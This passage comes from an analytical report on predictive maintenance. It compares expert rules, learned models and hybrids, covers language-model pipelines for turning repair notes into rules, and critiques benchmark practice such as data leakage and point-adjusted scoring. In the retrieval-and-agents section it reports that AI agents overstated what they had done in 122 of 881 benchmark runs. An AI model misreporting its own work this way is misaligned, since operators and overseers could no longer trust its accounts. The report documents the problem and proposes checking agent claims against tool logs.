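On the last 100 uses of the rolls, the advice matched the later grinding in 80 cases. The researchers picked ten of the other 20 to discuss with the experts. In three, the advice to stop was right after all, because a roll had a "pinch" that had to be removed. In another three, an expert rule was incomplete because it didn't account for the normally heavier loads on rolls in one position on the mill. Adding the position to the rules corrected these three cases. The forest was wrong in the remaining four.

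Being able to trace a mistake to either the forest or a rule is an advantage, and the correction required no retraining. It is less clear how much the expert rules improved the decisions, because the experts who judged the advice had also supplied the rules, and the researchers selected the cases they saw. It is also doubtful that the forest needed converting. The expert rules use only its final output, which the original forest could have supplied directly, and 25,657 rules are too many for anyone to read. The conversion also slowed the system so much that the rule software could not process all 1,957 test records at once.

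### When added knowledge makes a model worse

The most obvious danger is a rule that is wrong or has become wrong. Suppose the plant switches to a better grease, and a bearing that runs above 90 °C now lasts 150 hours. The rule still sets a limit of 100. If the model has enough data on such bearings, training settles where the two terms of the loss balance, at (150 + 100λ) / (1 + λ) hours:

| λ | Predicted life of the hot bearing |
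|---|---|
| 0 | 150 hours |
| 0.5 | 133 hours |
| 1 | 125 hours |
| 4 | 110 hours |

With λ at 4, good data have almost no influence, and the plant replaces bearings far too early. The usual safeguard is to train with several values of λ and keep the one with the smallest error on records held back from training. If the best value is close to zero, the rule is probably wrong or unnecessary. This check works only if the held-back records are recent enough to include the new grease.

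There is no good default weight for the rule term. After tuning, it had 34% of the total weight on the printing data and 6% on the synthetic data in Nordsieck's rule-based design, and 4% and 63% in the embedding-based design. A setting copied from another plant, or even another data set, could easily be too high.

Arias Chao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong knowledge by distorting the health parameters so that engine wear appeared 50% smaller or 50% larger than it was. The hybrid's error rose from 4.14 flights to 4.77 with understated wear and 4.66 with exaggerated wear, still slightly below the 4.95 of the network without physics. They conclude that the method is robust, but they also used NASA's scoring formula, which penalizes overestimates of remaining life more heavily than underestimates because overestimates are dangerous. The hybrid with exaggerated wear scored 0.59 on it,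 against 0.56 for the network without physics, where lower is better. That difference is within the variation between runs, so by this measure the distortion cancelled the hybrid's benefit without clearly causing harm. The distortion was also consistent, and a network can learn to compensate for a consistent error if its training data contain it too. An inconsistent error, such as a rule that is right for old pumps but wrong for new ones, would be harder to handle.

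Nordsieck's tests used only rules that experts had validated, which is the best case. Most of the rules the program extracted from operators' adjustments gave the wrong amount of adjustment, so a plant that skipped validation would be training its model largely on incorrect rules. A further test could shuffle the rules so that each defect is paired with the wrong adjustment. If shuffled rules help as much as real ones, the gain comes from the penalty making the network more cautious rather than from the experts' knowledge.

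Correct knowledge can also be useless if the data already contain it. Arias Chao and colleagues found that adding cleaned-up versions of the sensor readings reduced the error only from 4.95 to 4.90, well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from the health parameters, which the network could not easily infer. Similarly, an expert's vibration limit is likely to be redundant if the training set already has thousands of labelled vibration records. The expert's knowledge of a fault that has never happened is not redundant, because the data contain no examples of that fault.

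Expert knowledge may not always help when data are scarce. Besides the printing result, Nordsieck cites a study by Wilson and colleagues (2022) of a welding process for turbine parts, in which experts' knowledge was used to weight a model's inputs. These weights improved the fit by 4% with 60 data points, made little difference with 40 or 80, and made the predictions worse with 20. With so few data points, the results may be mostly chance, but a plant with so little data also has too few records to check whether its rules are helping.

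Hybrid systems also take engineering time. Hamilton and Ali list complexity and the need for several kinds of expertise among their main drawbacks. Arias Chao's method needs a physical model of the engine. Manufacturers generally have such a model from the design stage, but the owner of a 30-year-old pump may not. After any change to the machine, engineers have to check both the rules and the training data. It makes sense for most plants to begin with a few output checks, because engineers can add or remove them in an afternoon and see exactly which alarms each one changes. Penalties and special architectures are worth trying once a plant has enough confirmed faults to measure whether they reduce the error.

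## Using language models to gather and apply plant knowledge

Much of a plant's recorded knowledge is text, such as manuals, repair notes, shift logs and emails. Rule engines and most learned models can use little of it until somebody turns it into rows and numbers. A language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can read and write text directly. It can interview an expert, draft rules or FMECA rows from old repair notes, or answer a technician's question from the manuals. It can also work as an agent, querying sensor data and running calculations before it replies. Its output can be fluent but wrong in all of these jobs, so most of the engineering goes into building checks on that output.

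### Chatbots as interviewers

The structured interview is the easiest kind to automate because it already relies on fixed prompts such as "Is that always the case?". A chatbot can put those prompts to workers on any shift and draft rules from the transcript straight away. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a design for the energy sector that records experts in think-aloud sessions and structured interviews, then answers colleagues' questions from the recordings. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a chatbot to interview people about what new software should do and to avoid common interviewer errors. In *Delegating Process Knowledge Acquisition To Domain Experts Through Large Language Models*, Schinckus, Klievtsova and colleagues (2026) ran 39 sessions at three Belgian organisations, where language models helped experts record their own processes, a job that usually needs an analyst.

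*Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* gives the clearest comparison of what people and models supply, although it appears to have used the model in the role of an expert. The researchers interviewed human experts and ChatGPT about the game Dungeons & Dragons, then turned the answers into ontologies. Interviews took about 10 minutes with the model and 35 with a person, and the model's answers were better organized. The human experts supplied tacit knowledge and nuance that the model missed. Ontologies written by people also captured more of the information than those written by AI.

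The model was an old one, but the subject suited it because the game's rules are in print and players discuss them at length. Far less has been published about a particular machine such as pump 12, so interviewing a model is a poor substitute for interviewing the fitter. A model might instead interview the fitter, and a good test of how well it does so would be to repeat the surgeon studies with a chatbot asking the questions and count the steps it fails to draw out.

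### From a repair note to a rule

Repair notes are often the best written record of what mechanics know, and they are cheap to process in bulk. Suppose a mechanic has written: "P12 noisy since rebuild Tues. Brg 84C, vib 7.4. Realigned cplg, vib now 2.3. Brg ok." (The note and the figures that follow are invented.) A careful pipeline could turn it into a rule in six steps:

1. Fixed code looks up the pump's identity, the date of its last rebuild and its sensor readings, and expands abbreviations such as "brg" (bearing) and "cplg" (coupling) from a site list.
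2. The language model fills in a form with the symptoms, recent work, repair, result and cause. Beside each entry it copies the words that support it. The mechanic never wrote "misalignment", so the model marks that cause as inferred from the fact that realigning the coupling cured the vibration.
3. A program groups the form with similar ones and looks for a matching row in the FMECA table.
4. The model drafts a rule from the group: if vibration is above 6 mm/s and a crew rebuilt the pump within the past seven days, suspect misalignment first, even if the bearing is hot.
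5. Fixed code applies the draft to old records that the model did not use. Say it raises 12 alarms, of which 9 are right, and misses one misalignment. Precision is 75% and recall is 90%.
6. An experienced fitter reviews the rule alongside the source notes and the three false alarms.

The earlier two-rule program would have misdiagnosed this pump, because it diagnoses a worn bearing at 7.4 mm/s and 84 °C. The review can also add knowledge that is missing from the notes. Two of the three false alarms came from pumps that carry hot liquid. Fitters deliberately set these pumps slightly out of line when cold, because the metal expands as it warms and brings them into line. The fitter adds the condition that the pump has run for an hour, which removes both false alarms and raises precision to 90%.

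The same forms can produce a draft FMECA row, with misalignment as the cause and vibration as the effect. But notes describe only failures that happened and that somebody repaired, so an engineer has to add the rare ones and most of the criticality ratings. The reviewer should also see the rule's results on real cases, not just its wording, because language models are even better at writing plausible rules than the novices Burton and colleagues tested.

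### A manufacturer's documents as a graph

In *Bridging Expert Knowledge and AI*, Hemmer, Komljenovic and Warzecha applied the extraction step to a whole collection of documents. They were consultants to a manufacturer whose new engineers needed over two years of training, often because information was scattered across sales software, old databases and email. Their program infers a schema from sample passages, extracts entities to fit it, and stores them in a knowledge graph. The client's engineers checked the schema, and the graph had 982 entities of 11 types. When a user asks a question, the language model Claude 3.5 writes a query, puts the result into words, and refers the user to the source passage.

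The program found names and types for every entity and values for 98% of the specifications, but it found a temperature for only 12% of the operating conditions, a humidity for 6% and a pressure for 24%. Hemmer and colleagues don't say how many of the missing values were absent from the documents and how many the program overlooked. Either way, the graph would be a weak basis for diagnosis, because a limit is of little use without the conditions in which it applies.

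The pilot users were sales engineers looking up specifications, and their first reactions were enthusiastic. The paper doesn't measure how often the answers were right or how much time they saved. It reports that the documents used inconsistent terminology and were often out of date, and that engineers were more eager to use the graph than to contribute to it.

### Condition Insight: fixed evidence, limited conclusions

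IBM's Condition Insight restricts the language model much more. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues built it into the software that plants use to manage work orders, and describe it in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026). A user selects a machine and gets a summary of its condition, with reasons and recommended actions.

Fixed code first assembles the evidence. It picks out repeated symptoms and repairs from the work orders and summarizes each meter according to its type. For a meter that counts running hours, it calculates the increase between readings and flags any that fall outside the normal band. If a pump averages 150 hours a week with a standard deviation of 5, a band of three standard deviations either side runs from 135 to 165 hours, so the code flags a week of 90 hours. A drop between readings means that someone has reset the meter.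 The code then matches the work orders to failure mechanisms in the plant's existing failure table.

The language model receives this evidence instead of the raw time series. Its instructions limit it to this evidence and to failure mechanisms consistent with the table. It must label the machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and explain why. Separate coded rules also assign a label using the same criteria, such as delayed work orders, emergency repairs and meter anomalies. Developers use disagreements between the two labels to find errors in the model's reasoning. The system revises or withholds unsupported conclusions and never starts a repair itself.

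O'Donncha and colleagues ran the system on about 1,500 machines of 16 classes at 14 sites. It labelled a substantial share of them "Not Enough Data", which is reasonable for machines with little history. Practitioners estimated that gathering the same evidence by hand took 20 to 30 minutes per machine, whereas the system took 15 to 30 seconds. That comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the result.

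The evaluation compared the restricted instructions with a general request for a summary. A second language model judged whether the evidence supported each statement:

| Instructions | Evidence | Same label as the rules | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Work orders and machine profile | 68% | 0.7% |
| General | All | 70% | 0.3% |
| Restricted | Work orders and machine profile | 89% | 0.2% |
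| Restricted | All | 89% or 91% | 0.2% or 0.8% |

The paper's table and text give different pairs of figures for the last row. If 0.8% is correct, the full system made slightly more unsupported statements than any other version, though still very few.

The rise in agreement mostly shows that the model could follow its instructions, because the restricted instructions contain the criteria that the rules use. Nobody compared the labels with faults that mechanics later found, so if the model missed a fault that the rules can't detect, that would count as a success. The evaluation shows that the design usefully keeps a model close to its evidence, but it doesn't measure how often the diagnosis is right.

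### What models know about failures

*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a test of FMECA drafting. It tests whether models know which sensors can reveal which failure modes in ten kinds of machine. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, got 60.4% of the single-answer questions right, and three human experts averaged 60.2% on a selection of them. When the researchers reworded the questions and shuffled the options, o1's score fell to 44.2%. These scores are now out of date, but the finding that models did modestly better on machines about which more has been published may last longer.

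De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested newer models on what a technician should check after an alarm. They turned 118 expert rules, largely for heating and cooling equipment in buildings, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 (73.6%), GPT-5.4 (73.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.7%) effectively tied, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the questions. The models evidently know a lot about general maintenance practice.

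In a variant of the test, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original repair no longer fitted the condition, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. All eight models tested chose "None of the above" on at most 24% of the questions. They seem to have recognized a rule's general form without checking its content. Each extra arithmetic operation or comparison in a rule also cut Claude Opus 4.6's odds of a right answer by 47%.

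### Retrieval and agents

Retrieval lets a language model answer from a plant's manuals and logs instead of relying only on its training data. Software splits the documents into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model. An agent can also call tools, such as a database query or a vibration calculation, and use each result to choose its next step.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 tasks based on the chillers and air-handling units of a real data centre. One task asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use in a week when the available data show it switched off, and the right response is that there isn't enough data. GPT-4.1, the best of the older models tested, completed 65% of the tasks. In 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had done.

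Some of those failures came from the way the data were stored. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, moved the data into a knowledge graph and had GPT-4 write queries instead of reading documents. GPT-4's score on 139 of the tasks rose from 65% to 82–83% because the database now did the counting and cross-referencing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru make the graph database, so an independent repeat would be useful, but their explanation is sensible.

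Tools matter even more when the answer requires a calculation. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides 99 maintenance tasks and tools that run published algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Without the specialist tools, Opus's score fell to 25%. On five battery-life tasks, Opus with tools succeeded in all three attempts at every task. With retrieved text instead of tools, it succeeded in all three attempts at only one task. Most of the remaining errors were correct tool calls made in the wrong order. The scores with tools are probably inflated, because the same people wrote the tasks and the tools, and they revised or dropped any task that the tools couldn't solve.

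The newest tests ask agents to build the learned model themselves. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave each agent data from some machines and two hours to write a program that would work on others. They drew on 24 public data sets and ran the agents in September and October 2026. The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the program removes, with a minimum of zero:

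| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 |
| Gemma 4 (runs on local hardware) | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6 (runs on local hardware) | 14.3 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is a problem for a plant that can't let its data leave the site. Even Astra produced a program worse than the baseline in nearly one run in ten.

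A plant with a good diagnostic tool might add a language model to weigh the tool's diagnosis against other evidence. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The models were right in 64.7% of cases on their own and 77.4% when shown the tool's diagnosis, but the tool alone was right in 83.3%. The models mainly erred by sticking to their first answers. In the 295 cases where the model was wrong at first and the tool was right, the model stayed wrong in 140. In the 99 cases where the model was right at first and the tool was wrong, it switched to the tool's answer in only 15.

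Kim's prompt included the statement that the tool's output was not itself physical evidence. This may have led the models to give the output less weight, but the deficit remained when Kim varied the instructions. A plant should therefore compare the combined system with its existing tool before letting a model override the tool's output.

### Is the bottleneck gone?

Some argue that language models remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Elicitation in Industry 5.0*, a literature review, cites the staff time that traditional methods need and presents the models as a promising way to draw knowledge out of operators. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim in its title. Experts leave out most of their decisions when they teach, so a model given thousands of repair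 notes might describe the pattern in those decisions better than the experts can.

The opposing view is that the models can supply only knowledge that somebody has already written down. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who had Astra plan its programs from a description of each task and machine, without seeing any of the data values. Astra scored 29.5 when it carried out these plans on the data, compared with 44.2 when it designed freely with the data in view. On the 16 best-known data sets, the blind plans scored 8 to 12 points lower than the free designs. The other eight have less published about them and are more representative of most plants' equipment. On these, the gap was 27 to 30 points, although flaws in some of the data sets exaggerate it.

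But the same experiment shows that the second position is too strong. Given the data, the agent worked out facts about each machine that were not part of its general knowledge. A model that interviews a fitter can likewise ask for information that is in no document. The second position does hold for a model that answers from memory or manuals, which is how many plants will first use one.

Language models clearly make drafting rules less work. An expert still has to check the rules, and a plant could easily end up with 500 proposed rules and a fitter who has time to review 50. It would then make sense to start with the rules that would fire most often or do the most damage if wrong. Comparing the hours of expert time per correct rule, with and without a language model, would show whether the models save expert time overall.

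### Invented facts, wrong limits and local exceptions

An invented fact is the easiest of the three to catch. If the model has to copy the words that support each entry, as in step 2 of the pipeline, fixed code can confirm that those words are in the note. The code can't detect when the model has misread a real quotation, so the reviewer still needs to see the quotation beside the entry. Facts from the model's own memory need a label. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru let a model fill gaps in their graph, such as the failure modes of a machine the graph didn't cover, the software tagged every addition as coming from a language model. A plant can use such tags to keep unconfirmed facts out of any rule that stops a machine. For agents, the equivalent check is to compare what the agent reports with the log of the tools it ran.

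A wrong threshold is harder to spot because it usually looks like a number from a standard. A vibration limit that is right for a large machine on a concrete base may be far too high for a small pump. The reversed rules in DiagnosticIQ suggest that asking another language model to check the number offers little protection. A safer approach is for the model to leave the limit blank unless it can cite a document for that type of machine, and for fixed code to propose a value from the pump's healthy records. If healthy vibration averages 3.0 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm/s, three standard deviations above the average is 4.8 mm/s, so a draft limit of 7 mm/s would need an explanation. The code should also compare readings with the limit when the rule is in use, and a test with readings just above and just below the limit will show whether the inequality is reversed.

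Exceptions that apply to one site are the hardest to catch, because the draft may be correct everywhere else. The hot-liquid pumps are one example. O'Donncha and colleagues found that practitioners overrode Condition Insight mainly because of local knowledge or upcoming changes. The best safeguard is to ask for the reason at the time of the override and attach it to the machine as a condition, which is then reviewed like any other rule. New rules should also apply at first only to the machines whose records produced them. Li and colleagues found that agents completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but only 42.7% when they had to transfer knowledge from bearings to motors, so a rule that works on one pump should be tested again before it is used on another.

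## Comparing the approaches fairly

Many published comparisons of rules, learned models and hybrid systems come from people who built one of the systems. They may well be right about which is best, but how they set up the test can affect the scores more than the choice of method does. Plant staff should therefore check the set-up before the scores, and apply the same standards to their own trials.

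### Setting up the test

All the systems in a test have to predict the same thing from the same records. "The pump will fail within 24 hours" and "the pump has a fault now" are different targets, and the second is usually much easier to predict. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025), which describes a learned model of a heating and ventilation system, compares scores from different tests. Its model's lowest F1 score for any type of fault was 98%, which the paper compares with 80% for a rival. The 98% came from the researchers' own simulation, with 500 events for each type of fault, and the 80% came from a different paper, so these figures can't show which model is better.

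Researchers also need to keep the training records apart from the test records. Readings taken 15 minutes apart are often nearly identical. If a program assigns them to training and testing at random, most test readings will have a near-copy in the training data, and the score will mainly measure how well the model memorized that data. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the answer reaches a model's inputs or training data. Researchers can avoid it by training on records up to a certain date and testing on later ones. If the plant wants to use the system on machines that weren't in the training data, researchers should also test it on machines whose records were left out of training entirely.

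Two public data sets show how to compare approaches fairly on real equipment. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides 95 stretches of data from 36 wind turbines, of which 44 lead up to a fault and 51 show normal operation. Each has a year of training data, to cover every season, followed by 4 to 98 days for testing. The researchers added varying amounts of data before and after each event, because otherwise the length of the test period could reveal whether it contained a fault.

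The second data set covers 93 district heating substations, which transfer heat from a city's pipes to a building. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) took the faults from service reports in which a technician had confirmed and corrected the problem. Training data stop two weeks before the event, so the model can't learn from the early stages of the fault it has to detect. The researchers also removed repeat reports and faults inside the customer's own heating system, which the substation's sensors can't detect.

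Every test also needs simple baselines. The simplest are a system that never raises an alarm and one that always does. The plant's existing thresholds should be included too. Engineers should tune them on the training data as carefully as they tune the model, because beating only untuned thresholds is weak evidence that a learned model is useful. Some of this tuning can be automated. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) describes one language model that writes detection rules as code and another that compares a better version of the rules with a worse one and suggests improvements.

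A low error rate can still mean many false alarms for a crew. In the district heating test, a neural network trained on normal operation correctly recognized 98% of normal readings. A substation takes a reading every ten minutes, or 1,008 a week, so a 2% error rate means about 20 wrongly flagged readings a week, or nearly 1,900 across all 93 substations. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also scored whole events. The network caught 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, on average 3.9 days ahead. It scored 0.83 on a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall.

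In use, a utility would probably get lower precision than even this result. The test had 55 faults and 65 normal periods, but a real substation has only about 1.5 incident reports a year. Normal weeks far outnumber faults, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The effect is stronger for equipment that operates all day. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) reports about 99.99% precision and 0.01% false positives for a model that monitors the machines that switch trains between tracks. If the false-positive figure is a share of healthy movements, a railway with 1,000 of these machines, each moving 100 times a day, would get about ten false alarms a day. If the model also correctly flagged ten real faults a day, its precision would be about 50%.

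Reporting false alarms per week avoids this problem, because the figure doesn't depend on how many faults the researchers chose to include. They should also report warning time and count a failure as caught only if the crew had time to act.

### Putting a price on the alarms

The F1 score ignores what each kind of mistake costs, so it can favour the more expensive system. Suppose a plant has 10 failures in a year. A missed failure costs 50,000 and a false alarm costs 500 for the inspection. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

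| | Rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 6 | 8 |
| False alarms | 20 | 200 |
| Cost of missed failures | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cost | 210,000 | 200,000 |
| F1 score | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The rules have a much higher F1 score, but the model is slightly cheaper. It raises 180 more false alarms but saves 100,000 on missed failures, so it remains cheaper as long as a false alarm costs less than 100,000 / 180, or about 556. If an inspection means stopping a production line, a false alarm will cost far more than that, and the rules will be much cheaper.

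The table leaves out the planned repairs that follow correct alarms. If each costs 5,000, the rules' total rises by 30,000 and the model's by 40,000, so both come to 240,000. There are also too few failures to show which system is better. Suppose the model caught the same six failures as the rules and two more. If two equally good systems differ on two failures, there is a 50% chance that one of them will catch both.

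Each system should also be tested at the setting where it costs least. Raising the model's alarm threshold might cut its false alarms from 200 to 60 but make it miss one more failure. Excluding planned repairs, the model would then cost 150,000 + 30,000 = 180,000, which is less than either column in the table. Engineers should choose that threshold on separate records before the test, because anyone who tries 50 thresholds on the test data will find one that looks good by luck. Gück and colleagues mention two wind industry competitions that scored fault detection entries by the cost of maintenance and the savings that predictions could bring.

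### Rules, a model and a hybrid at a nuclear facility

*Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on one working machine, which few studies have done. The machine takes samples of nuclear material in 13-step cycles of preparing, heating, sampling, cooling and disconnecting. The facility was getting 6 samples a month instead of 15, mainly because of faults in the sampling step. The researchers had data from 55 cycles in 2021 and 2022, including minute-by-minute readings of pressure, temperature and angle.

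The facility already monitored the machine with expert rules. One stops the cycle if the temperature passes 314 °C at a certain point in the heating step, and another if the machine tilts outside the range from −31° to 40°. These rules respond to a fault that has already begun, so they gave no advance warning. The researchers then trained learned models with and without expert knowledge. The best one overall was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Its F1 scores were:

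| | 3 hours ahead | 12 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 56.36% | 32.21% | 12.43% |
| Hybrid | 90.36% | 91.46% | 93.12% |

The hybrid's excellent one-day warning can't be compared directly with the learned model's mediocre three-hour warning to judge the value of expert knowledge, because the two models were predicting different things. The learned model had to predict faults that the automation system had logged, of which there were 73 in a data set of 4,666 rows, each covering 15 minutes. For the hybrid, the researchers used expert rules to rebuild the target, which then marked 1,490 of 5,994 rows as faults. The data covered 55 cycles, so many of those 1,490 are probably successive rows from the same fault rather than separate breakdowns.

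The new target is easier to score well on. A system that always predicts "fault" would have a precision of 24.9% (1,490 / 5,994) and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of about 40%. On the old target, its F1 score would be about 3%, assuming that all 73 faults remained after the researchers merged the one-minute readings into 15-minute rows.

The hybrid's inputs are a more serious problem. The researchers added columns to its data set for the cause, severity and consequence of a fault "when a fault is observed", and another for its priority. They then defined the target as a severe fault that stops the cycle and has top priority, which combines three of those columns. If the model received those columns for the same moment as the target, it could predict the target correctly in every row without using the sensor readings.

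The paper doesn't explain how the researchers shifted the data to forecast 3, 12 and 24 hours ahead. If they moved the target forward correctly, the extra columns describe a fault that is already under way. The automation system keeps a fault switched on until a technician resets it, so a fault now makes a fault a few hours later more likely. The model could then score well by predicting that existing faults would continue, which wouldn't help a crew prevent them.

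The scores at different horizons also point to leakage. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, and the learned model's did, but the hybrid's improved slightly. The improvement could be chance, but the lack of any decline is harder to explain, particularly since the data barely cover a 24-hour horizon. Both data sets concentrate on the heating and sampling steps. The hybrid's 5,994 rows come to about 27 hours per cycle, so a 24-hour forecast within a cycle could use only the first few hours. The learned model's come to about 21 hours per cycle, so a 24-hour forecast would, on average, have to start from an earlier cycle.

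The researchers used 60% of the data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Their general method calls for a split that reflects how faults develop over time, but they don't report how they divided the 55 cycles in the case study. If they assigned rows at random, parts of the same fault would appear in both training and testing. The cycle number is also an input, so a model could learn which cycles had faults. Both models had this input, but the hybrid could benefit more from it because its target contained many more fault rows.

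The published scores can't all be right, either. Accuracy and F1 together determine what share of the test rows were correctly predicted faults:

share = (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

For the LightGBM hybrid at 24 hours, this formula gives correctly predicted faults as 5.3% of the test rows. Even if every error was a missed fault, faults made up at most 6.1% of the rows. For another hybrid on the same task, a random forest with an accuracy of 86.23% and an F1 score of 62.21%, the formula gives 11.3%, so faults made up at least that share. The two results can't both be right for the same test set. If the lower figure is right, always predicting "fault" would give an F1 score of about 11% on the test, not 40%. The formula also shows that the learned model's 56.36% at three hours depends on only about four correctly predicted fault rows.

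Expert knowledge still helped the researchers keep or reconstruct records that standard cleaning deleted, which left 860,000 one-minute readings instead of 790,000. They also used it to identify fault conditions that were missing from the automation log. The facility could use this information about faults whether or not it adopts a learned model. But the study doesn't establish that a hybrid can warn of a new sampling fault a day ahead.

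A better test would train both models on both targets, without any column that can be filled in only after a fault appears. It would hold back the last 11 cycles and count how many failed sampling steps got a warning before they began. Only people with access to the confidential data could run this test.

### Water treatment, rail and ventilation

Learned models clearly beat simple thresholds on SWaT, a small water treatment plant that researchers built for testing. It has 51 sensors, and its records include simulated attacks and equipment faults. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a basic range check, which raises an alarm whenever a sensor leaves the range it had in normal operation. The check had an F1 score of 0.23, hardly better than the 0.22 for random alarms. Principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how the sensors normally vary together, scored 0.83. For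 example, a falling tank level and a running inlet pump may each be normal, but the combination suggests a leak. An engineer could write a rule for that combination, so the result is evidence against single-sensor limits more than against expert rules in general.

The choice of sensors strongly affects scores on WADI, a related water distribution test bed. With all 127 sensors, the range check scored 0.10, the same as random alarms. With the 112 sensors that some researchers use, it scored 0.47. PCA rose from 0.50 to 0.66 and the best deep network from 0.35 to 0.57. Someone who compared the range check on 112 sensors with the deep network on 127 would wrongly conclude that the range check was better.

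On the Porto metro, a learned model gave earlier warnings than the trains' built-in threshold. The trains need compressed air to open their doors, and they have no backup compressor. A warning light comes on when the pressure drops below 7 bar, but the aim is to warn staff two hours before that so they can take the train out of service safely. Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, trained an autoencoder on a little over a month of data and tested it on the next two months, which included two known failures. It detected an air leak 2 hours 43 minutes before the warning light came on and an oil leak more than two days before, with no false alarms.

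The researchers then extracted rules from the autoencoder's alarms and found that one sensor was enough. If the airflow goes above about 16 cubic metres an hour at any time in a 30-minute period, the rule classifies that period as part of a failure. A threshold on the right sensor would have caught both failures, but nobody had written that rule before the learned model revealed the pattern. Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues had also used rules to explain an autoencoder's alarms in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024), which describes a similar design. Jakobs and colleagues argue that earlier rules of this kind were too complicated. Their own simpler rules would need little computing power and be easy for a mechanic to check.

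Two failures are too few to show that either the model or the rule is reliable. According to the paper, the researchers found the alarm settings that gave a perfect score after they had trained the model, which suggests they chose those settings knowing the test results. The fair next step would be to fix both the settings and the 16-cubic-metre rule in advance, then test them on other trains.

*Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) collects results from many studies of building ventilation and cooling. Some of them suggest that the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of model. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, had a false alarm rate of about 7% when its inputs were the differences between measured and expected readings. With inputs from a fitted model of how the system changes over time, its rate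 was about 0.1%, while a small neural network with that kind of input had a rate of about 2%. But the collection lists no detection rates for these systems, so the one with the lowest false alarm rate could miss many faults. The chiller study described earlier is stronger evidence for using engineering knowledge, because its physics-based penalty both reduced false alarms and improved detection.

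### Simple methods and deep networks

Many papers on fault detection propose more elaborate neural networks than earlier ones. Sarfraz and colleagues tested whether the extra complexity helped and found that much of the apparent progress came from a scoring method called point adjustment. If a fault lasts for 1,000 readings and the detector flags one of them, point adjustment counts all 1,000 as correctly detected.

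Suppose there are 9,000 normal readings and one fault that lasts 1,000 readings, and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. It flags about 90 normal readings and 10 from the fault, so its ordinary F1 score is 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 90 + 990) = 0.02. With point adjustment, all 1,000 fault readings count as caught because at least one was flagged, and the score becomes 2,000 / (2,000 + 90) = 0.96. Random flagging is almost certain to hit a long fault at least once, so the program scores well without having learned anything.

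The same thing happened on the water treatment data:

| Method | F1 with point adjustment | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Range check | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep network) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (deep network) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |

Random alarms beat every deep network under point adjustment. On the ordinary score, PCA did slightly better than the best deep network. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained simple linear models to imitate the deep networks, and these detected faults about as well. GDN scored 0.810 and its linear imitation scored 0.808. Anything the networks learned beyond what the linear models captured added little to fault detection on this data set.

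The researchers picked each method's alarm threshold on the test data, as earlier papers had done, so all these scores are probably too high. They also call SWaT flawed and recommend retiring it as a benchmark. PCA's small lead over GDN therefore means little, but the result for random alarms is enough to discredit point adjustment.

Later studies support part of this conclusion. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) rejects point adjustment for the same reason and scores every method without it. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares a deep network with PCA and sets thresholds the same way for both, which separates the effect of the model from that of the threshold. *Federated Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industrial Automation* (2026) found that newer types of network did not automatically do better on repetitive machine data.

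The strongest support comes from Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*. They used ordinary linear regression to predict each reading from the ones before it, and raised an alarm when the prediction was far off. On SWaT, the regression scored a point-adjusted F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the best of six more complex models. The researchers also used a stricter score, which counts each fault once and requires detection within about five readings of its start. Regression still led on that score, with 0.16 against 0.05 for the best of the others, but neither would be much use to an operator who needed a prompt alarm.

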